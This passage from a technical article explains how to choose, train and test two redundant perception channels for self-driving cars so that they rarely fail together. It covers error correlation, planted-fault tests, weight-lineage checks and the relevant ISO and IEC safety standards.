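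Traffic signs are an intermediate case. They are designed to reflect light, so they stand out in lidar data. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that adding lidar depth and reflectivity to a camera detector improved its results, especially for distant signs. But the camera still supplied most of the detail. Lidar helps locate a sign, but it can't reliably replace the camera for reading it.

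A car can therefore have two channels for obstacles and only one for traffic lights. A second camera with a different backbone could provide some redundancy for the lights, but low sun behind a light could still make both cameras fail. The traffic light could also transmit its state by radio, which requires equipment at the junction and in the car.

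## Choosing a combination and showing that it worked

Most ways of making a second channel more different from the first also make it less accurate. A team therefore has to work out how much accuracy it can give up, then check that the two channels fail together as rarely as intended.

### When a weaker channel is the better partner

The joint-failure formula quantifies the trade-off. The numbers in this table are illustrative, and the first channel is wrong on 1% of inputs in every row.

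| Second channel's error rate | ρ with the first channel | Both wrong | First channel's failures that it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6 | 0.60% | 40% |
| 2% | 0.4 | 0.58% | 42% |
| 3% | 0.4 | 0.71% | 29% |

A channel with twice the error rate is a slightly better partner here because its errors overlap less with the first channel's, but one with three times the error rate is worse. The break-even error rate rises as the correlation falls, from about 2.2% at ρ = 0.4 to 3.7% at ρ = 0.3 and 7.6% at ρ = 0.2.

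The last column is the most useful one to measure. The first channel stays the same, so the number of shared failures depends only on how the second channel does on the inputs that the first gets wrong. If the car brakes when either channel reports a pedestrian, it still brakes when only the second channel misses one. A team can therefore compare candidates for the second channel by testing them on a collection of the first channel's failures.

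The difference between the first two rows is too small to act on. In a test of 10,000 frames, the first channel would fail on about 100, and the second channel would also fail on about 60 of those in one case and 58 in the other. Distinguishing a difference this small from chance would take roughly 250,000 frames.

Accuracy also matters when only one channel is working. If mud covers the first channel's sensor, a second channel with a 3% error rate misses three times as many pedestrians as one with 1%. The balance can also change with conditions, so the team should measure error rates and correlations at night, in rain and in fog, and repeat the calculation for each.

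### More difference means more false braking

The same rule that catches more pedestrians also lets through more false alarms. If the channels raise false alarms on shares $f_1$ and $f_2$ of empty frames, then

$$P(\text{false braking}) = f_1 + f_2 - P(\text{both raise a false alarm})$$

Suppose each channel reports a nonexistent pedestrian on 0.1% of empty frames, and the car brakes if either channel reports one. The car then brakes falsely on 0.14% of empty frames if the correlation between the channels' false alarms is 0.6, and on 0.19% if it is 0.1. In this case, making the channels more different can at most double the false-braking rate of a single channel. A weaker second channel can increase false braking more. If it raises false alarms on 0.5% of empty frames, the car brakes falsely on at least 0.5% of them.

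Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a worked example for a stop-sign detector, treats false detections as a hazard because a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind. The detector must find the sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres and may report a nonexistent one in at most 1% of frames. Two detectors that each just met the 1% limit could break it as a pair, with false reports in up to 2% of frames.

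Nagao and Machida tested all 21 pairs of seven detectors in their driving simulator. FCOS and SSD shared the fewest errors, at 7.1%. But when the system accepted every object that either one reported, their average precision was 0.551, lower than the 0.570 of FCOS alone. RT-DETR and RetinaNet shared 8.2% of errors and reached 0.591, which tied for the highest of any pair but was barely above the 0.588 of RetinaNet alone. Adding a fifth detector to a group of four lowered average precision from 0.588 to 0.563, even though the group then shared slightly fewer errors.

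SSD was the weakest of the five detectors with published individual scores, and it belonged to both the pair with the lowest rate of shared errors and the pair with the highest. Its rate with YOLOv5n was 15.8%. Nagao and Machida attribute good coverage to differences in architecture, but SSD and YOLOv5n also have different architectures, so a team can't choose a pair from the designs alone.

A team can reduce false braking by having the car wait until one channel has reported the same person in several frames. This works because a real pedestrian appears in dozens of frames, while many false alarms last only one or two. However, it delays braking by a fraction of a second and doesn't prevent false braking for a billboard that looks like a person for as long as it is in view. The car could also brake gently when one channel reports a person and hard only when both do, but this gives less protection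 when only one channel detects someone close ahead.

To compare pairs fairly, the team should first adjust the confidence thresholds so that every pair has the same total false-alarm rate. Otherwise a pair can miss fewer pedestrians simply because it reports more detections overall.

### Training the channels to fail differently

The four design choices change the ingredients of a channel in the hope that its errors will change too. A more direct approach is to reward different errors during training. The penalty that Gottschalk and colleagues used does this by adding a term to the training loss for each training image x that network 1 gets wrong:

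$$-\lambda \log\left(1 - p_2(\hat{y}_1 \mid x)\right)$$

Here $\hat{y}_1$ is network 1's wrong answer, $p_2$ is the probability network 2 assigns to that answer, and λ sets the strength. A matching term handles network 2's errors.

On handwritten letters, a moderate penalty slightly improved the two networks' combined answer, but the strongest penalty lowered average accuracy by almost 20 percentage points. For a car that brakes when either channel reports a hazard, the relevant measure is how often both channels fail together. The published correlations imply that the moderate penalty reduced this rate on the letters from about 6.5% to a little over 5%, if the two networks were about equally accurate.

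The penalty helped mostly on images classified with low confidence. For letters, it lowered ρ from 0.44 to 0.07 in the eighth with the lowest confidence, but ρ stayed at 1.0 in the quarter with the highest. For small photographs, ρ fell from 1.0 to 0.89 in the eighth with the highest confidence.

A strong penalty can also lower the correlation by making some of the networks much less accurate. When Gottschalk and colleagues trained five networks together with a strong penalty, one kept 91% accuracy and another fell to 39%. The average correlation dropped from 0.70 to 0.43, but the share of letters that at least one network got right also fell, from 96% to 93%. When they penalized the correlation itself, the correlations became negative, but the group's performance improved even less.

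In *Exploring new ways*, Wald, Ulrich and colleagues (2023) penalized similar features instead of similar errors. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 and then a second. While training the second, they used a linear function to predict its features in a middle layer from the first network's features, and raised the loss when the prediction was good.

The features in the chosen layer became almost completely dissimilar, but the overlap in errors changed much less. Cohen's kappa between two networks fell from 52% to 44–46%, depending on the layer. The second network lost at most 0.4 percentage points of accuracy. These figures imply that both networks were wrong on about 2.5% of images in the best case, compared with 2.9% without the penalty and 0.3% if their errors were independent.

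That is a modest improvement with little loss of accuracy, and the method suits a channel trained from scratch because the pretrained channel can be finished first. Wald and colleagues do not determine which new features the second network learns. Another practical limit is that the error penalty acts only on training images that one network gets wrong, and a large network may get almost all of its training images right. A team would then need to apply the penalty to images that the first channel has not trained on.

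### Two budgets for the pedestrian detector

Suppose a small team has 2,000 labelled photographs and one camera. It has four realistic options.

| Combination | Main drawback | Common causes that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Two heads on one frozen backbone | Errors probably overlap most | Backbone, pretraining images, labels, camera |
| One checkpoint, frozen in one channel and fine-tuned in the other | Both keep blind spots that the labels don't cover | Checkpoint, pretraining images, labels, camera |
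| Two backbones with different objectives | One may suit the task badly | Labels, camera, probably some pretraining images |
| One pretrained channel and one from scratch | The second is too inaccurate | Labels, camera |

The last option leaves the fewest common causes but is the easiest to rule out. With so few photographs, the from-scratch detectors in the COCO experiments performed far worse than the pretrained ones. To make up for this weaker performance, the second channel's errors would have to overlap very little with the first's.

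The best choice is probably two backbones trained with different objectives and no common teacher, such as CLIP and the largest DINOv2. The team should test each backbone alone before pairing them. With so few labels, it makes sense to freeze both backbones and train a separate head on each, which also protects accuracy in unfamiliar conditions.

Of the remaining common causes, shared labels would then take the least work to reduce. At five minutes per photograph, the lowest estimate from Gottschalk and colleagues, a second set of annotators could label all 2,000 in about 170 hours, and each channel could train on its own set of labels. Both sets would still be affected by any gaps in the photographs and any mistakes in the written instructions.

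A small dataset also gives weak evidence. If the team holds back 500 pedestrians for testing, the first channel might miss 25 of them and the second might miss ten of those 25. The true share of the first channel's misses that the second repeats could then be anywhere from about 21% to 61%. The team has to choose mainly on lineage and published results, because its own test can't distinguish a good pair from a mediocre one.

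Now suppose a larger team has 100,000 labelled frames and can add a lidar.

| Combination | Common causes that remain |
|---|---|
| Two different pretrained backbones on one camera | Camera, low sun, labels, probably some pretraining images |
| A pretrained and a from-scratch channel on one camera | Camera, low sun, labels |
| Pretrained camera channel, lidar channel distilled from the same backbone | The backbone's blind spots, labels, fog, distance, hidden pedestrians |
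| Pretrained camera channel, lidar channel from random weights | Labels, fog, distance, hidden pedestrians |

All four also share the routes that the test vehicles drove, and possibly a clock, a power supply and a computer. The last combination is the best, provided that the team keeps the camera network out of the lidar network's training, which rules out using the camera backbone as a teacher or letting the camera channel draw the lidar labels. If the lidar network needs more data than the labelled scans provide, the team can pretrain it on their own unlabelled scans.

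With this much data, the camera channel can start from the strongest available backbone and train its head first, then all its weights. The team can also create separate labels for rare cases, such as wheelchair users, and should look for these cases in both sensors' recordings. Fog makes both sensors less reliable, and driving more slowly may be the simplest solution.

The choice is hardest for a team with plenty of data but no second sensor. A second public backbone offers accuracy, while a channel pretrained on the team's own video shares less lineage with the first channel. The evidence for separate pretraining comes mainly from small language models, so the team should build both and count how many of the first channel's failures each one catches.

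### Testing both channels on the same inputs

A paired test runs both channels on the same recordings and counts how often both are wrong. The team needs one set of recordings that represents ordinary driving and another chosen to be harder, with fog, night scenes and people who are rare in the training data. The team should keep the results from the two sets separate, because a pair of channels with few shared failures in daylight can have many at night.

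Hawkins describes several useful precautions for a single detector. People not involved in development assemble the final test data. They add images at the extremes of each condition, and combinations that are hard for human drivers, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light. They gradually increase artificial haze to find where the detector fails. The chosen model stays above the required average precision of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5.

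The team can record the haze level at which each of the two channels first stops detecting each pedestrian. If both usually lose the same pedestrian at the same level, the second channel adds little, even if each passes the test on its own. If one channel uses lidar, the team also has to simulate the effect of fog on laser pulses, and it should check both simulations against real recordings.

The team should choose the two models as a pair, then run the final test on data that wasn't used to choose them. Hawkins trains many candidate models and picks the one with the best balance of misses and false alarms, which makes sense for a single detector. Seven candidates give 21 possible pairs, and if one pair has the fewest shared failures in a single test, some of its lead is probably due to luck.

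Paired tests count shared failures but don't show what caused them. To learn whether an upstream flaw can reach both channels, the team can plant one in a test copy of the pretrained model, using the yellow-square method. The team then builds both channels from that copy exactly as planned and pastes the square onto test pedestrians that both channels normally detect.

Suppose the square makes the first channel miss 200 of 1,000 pedestrians and the second miss five. If the second also misses five when the team builds it without the planted fault, the square is probably just covering part of the person. If the second instead misses 120 with the planted fault and five without it, the fault has reached it by some route. Since the team knows where the fault started, it can remove possible routes one at a time and repeat the test.

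Planting a fault is especially useful for testing channels that share no weights. A team can plant the fault in the model that drafts its labels or acts as a teacher, then check whether the channel trained from scratch picks it up. For a lidar channel, the cue has to be something a laser can measure, such as an object with an unusual shape. The team should try several faults, because a negative result covers only faults similar to the planted one, and a subtle blind spot may transfer differently from a bright yellow square.

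### Why a small correlation is expensive to prove

Redundancy is attractive because testing two independent channels takes far less data than testing one system. Suppose the car may miss at most one pedestrian in a million. If it misses none in n encounters, the team can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below about 3/n, so a direct test takes 3 million encounters. Two independent channels could each miss one in 1,000. Testing them to that level takes about 3,700 encounters per channel, or 7,400 for both.

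The saving depends on ρ being no more than about 0.001, and the team has to show that as well. If the true correlation is zero, an estimate from N encounters has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{N}$. Gottschalk and colleagues use this to calculate how many are needed to show that ρ is small enough:

$$N \approx \frac{z^2}{p_{\text{tol}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{tol}}$ is the failure rate allowed for the whole system, and $z$ depends on the required confidence. With $z^2 = 2.7$, the lowest value used, and a limit of one in a million, the result is 2.7 million encounters. The direct test took 3 million, so the saving is only about 10%.

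Evidence about a very small correlation has to come from joint failures, the same rare events that the direct test looks for. Even to support the less ambitious claim that the second channel catches at least 90% of the first one's misses, the team needs about 30 such misses, all caught by the second channel. If the first channel misses one pedestrian in 1,000, collecting 30 misses takes about 30,000 encounters. Those results would show that the pair misses at most one pedestrian in 10,000, but 30,000 encounters without a joint failure would show that on their own.

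A team can get more out of its data by concentrating on hard scenes. If the first channel misses one pedestrian in ten on rainy nights, 300 rainy-night encounters provide the 30 misses. The result applies only to rainy nights, so the team also has to estimate how common they are and argue that it has covered the other kinds of dangerous scene. This replaces some of the data with assumptions, but other people can examine them.

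Hardly anyone can afford to show safety directly by testing on labelled data. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that labelling enough frames to show that a car's perception is safer than a human driver would cost at least 1.16 trillion euros, about a third of Germany's economic output in 2019.

### Checking the lineage record

A test of realistic size can't prove independence, so a team also has to know what its channels have in common. Published records of a model's origins are often incomplete. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a count in which more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, document no parent model. The field for naming one is optional, and the site doesn't verify it.

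Weight-comparison tests can fill some of these gaps. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that matches each hidden unit in a layer of one network with the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether the matches follow the original order. Because the order of hidden units is arbitrary, two networks trained from separate random weights would have similar units in the same positions only by chance. Fine-tuning mostly keeps the units where they were. If the matches follow the original order much more closely than chance would explain, the networks almost certainly share an ancestor.

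Among 21 language models with the same architecture, the tests identified all 69 related pairs. They still worked for a model whose further training was more than a third as long as its original training. A second version of the test works across architectures and can find individual layers in one model that came from another, but it gives no exact probability of error.

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, compare residual blocks, the units in which most modern networks add a correction to their input. For each block, they multiply the block's weight matrices to get one square matrix M with d rows, then remove the part that all trained networks tend to have in common:

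$$R = M - \frac{\mathrm{tr}(M)}{d}\, I$$

The trace, tr(M), is the sum of the diagonal entries of M, and I is the identity matrix. If the remainders R of two networks are similar, the networks are probably related. On small language models, this score perfectly separated 21 related pairs from 24 unrelated ones. It requires both networks to have the same number of layers and width.

Most of this work concerns language models. Thakur and Khoury also found the common pattern in the matrices of image networks, but didn't test the lineage score on them. *Witness Overlap* (2026) reports that an earlier method for identifying a fine-tuned model's parent was tested mainly on image models. A perception team should therefore first try any test on image backbones whose ancestry it knows, including its own fine-tuned copies and some separately pretrained networks.

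Bin Adil and Aamir's tool may also need a different threshold for this use. They designed it to avoid falsely accusing a developer of copying, so it reports a match only at a probability of 90% or more. In their main test, it found all 13 true parents and raised no false alarms among 107 unrelated pairs. For redundant channels, missing a related model is worse than raising a false alarm, so the team should treat a result between 50% and 90%, labeled "unresolved", as a shared ancestor until they can rule it out.

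None of these tests detects distillation. Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if they started from separate random weights, even if one learned from the other's outputs or both used the same data. Thakur and Khoury likewise classify a distilled student as unrelated to its teacher. The Base and Large versions of DINOv2 could pass as unrelated despite having the same teacher. A weight test can reveal an undocumented shared checkpoint but can't show that the channels have separate lineages. The team has to rely on documents and planted faults to check for shared teachers, images and labels.

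### What the standards require

For road vehicles, the main standard on shared failures is ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2018), or ISO 26262-9. It requires an analysis of dependent failures and includes a framework for identifying them. It also covers decomposition, the division of a safety requirement between redundant elements. As Kirchner and colleagues explain, each element can meet a lower integrity level if the elements are independent. Manufacturers can therefore save a lot of work by claiming independence, so the claim is worth checking carefully.

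The standard is a poor fit for shared blind spots because it covers hazards from malfunctions and excludes a system's nominal performance. A detector that runs exactly as built but has never learned to recognize wheelchair users hasn't malfunctioned in the ordinary sense. ISO 21448 covers hazards of that kind, which arise when a system works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation.

ISO is revising ISO 26262-9. According to ISO's listing, the comment period for a working draft of the third edition closed on 3 March 2026. The revision of ISO 26262-8, which covers supporting processes, is further along, with a vote on a full draft scheduled for 14 October 2026.

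IEC 61508-6, part of the general standard for electronic safety systems, offers a number instead. Its beta factor β is the share of a channel's failures that come from a common cause and so disable the other channels too. For two identical channels with failure probability p, the joint failure probability is roughly

$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta p + \left((1-\beta)p\right)^2$$

This is almost the same as the formula with ρ. The 2010 edition estimates β from a checklist covering factors such as physical separation, diversity and environmental testing, which gives values from about 0.5% to 10%. The method is for hardware failures and predates the use of pretrained networks in such systems. Applying it to two neural networks could be badly misleading. In the first row of the break-even table, the second channel repeats 60% of the first one's failures, which is six times the highest of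 those values.

The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* lists redundancy, ensembles and diversity among its measures for controlling AI risks and has an annex on applying IEC 61508. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) adapts the report's redundancy patterns for vehicles and extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. The requirements in Hawkins include sufficient architectural or development measures, an argument that those measures are effective, and a safety analysis of the system's outputs and, where practicable, its architecture.

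ISO/PAS 8800 addresses pretrained weights, but separately from redundancy. The August 2024 draft has an annex of guidance with separate headings for architectural redundancy, transfer learning and distillation. It places transfer learning among the training measures and distillation among the steps for fitting a model to the vehicle's computer. The draft also reviews how Parts 4 and 6 of ISO 26262 need to change for machine learning, but it does not review Part 9 in this way. None of its headings concerns weights shared between redundant channels. ISO has listed the published edition for revision since February 2026.

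Hawkins's worked example shows how a shared ancestor can enter a project that follows the process. To reduce costs, the developers start the stop-sign detector from weights trained for an autonomous truck. They justify this on the grounds that the driving scenes are similar, and they keep a log of their design decisions. The car has several parallel channels, but the example includes no check of whether another channel uses the same weights.

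A team can address this gap without waiting for the revisions by listing each checkpoint, teacher model, image collection and set of labels as a possible cause in its dependent-failure analysis, alongside the power supply and the clock. For each cause, the team should record the channels it affects, the measure taken against it and the test result that supports the measure.
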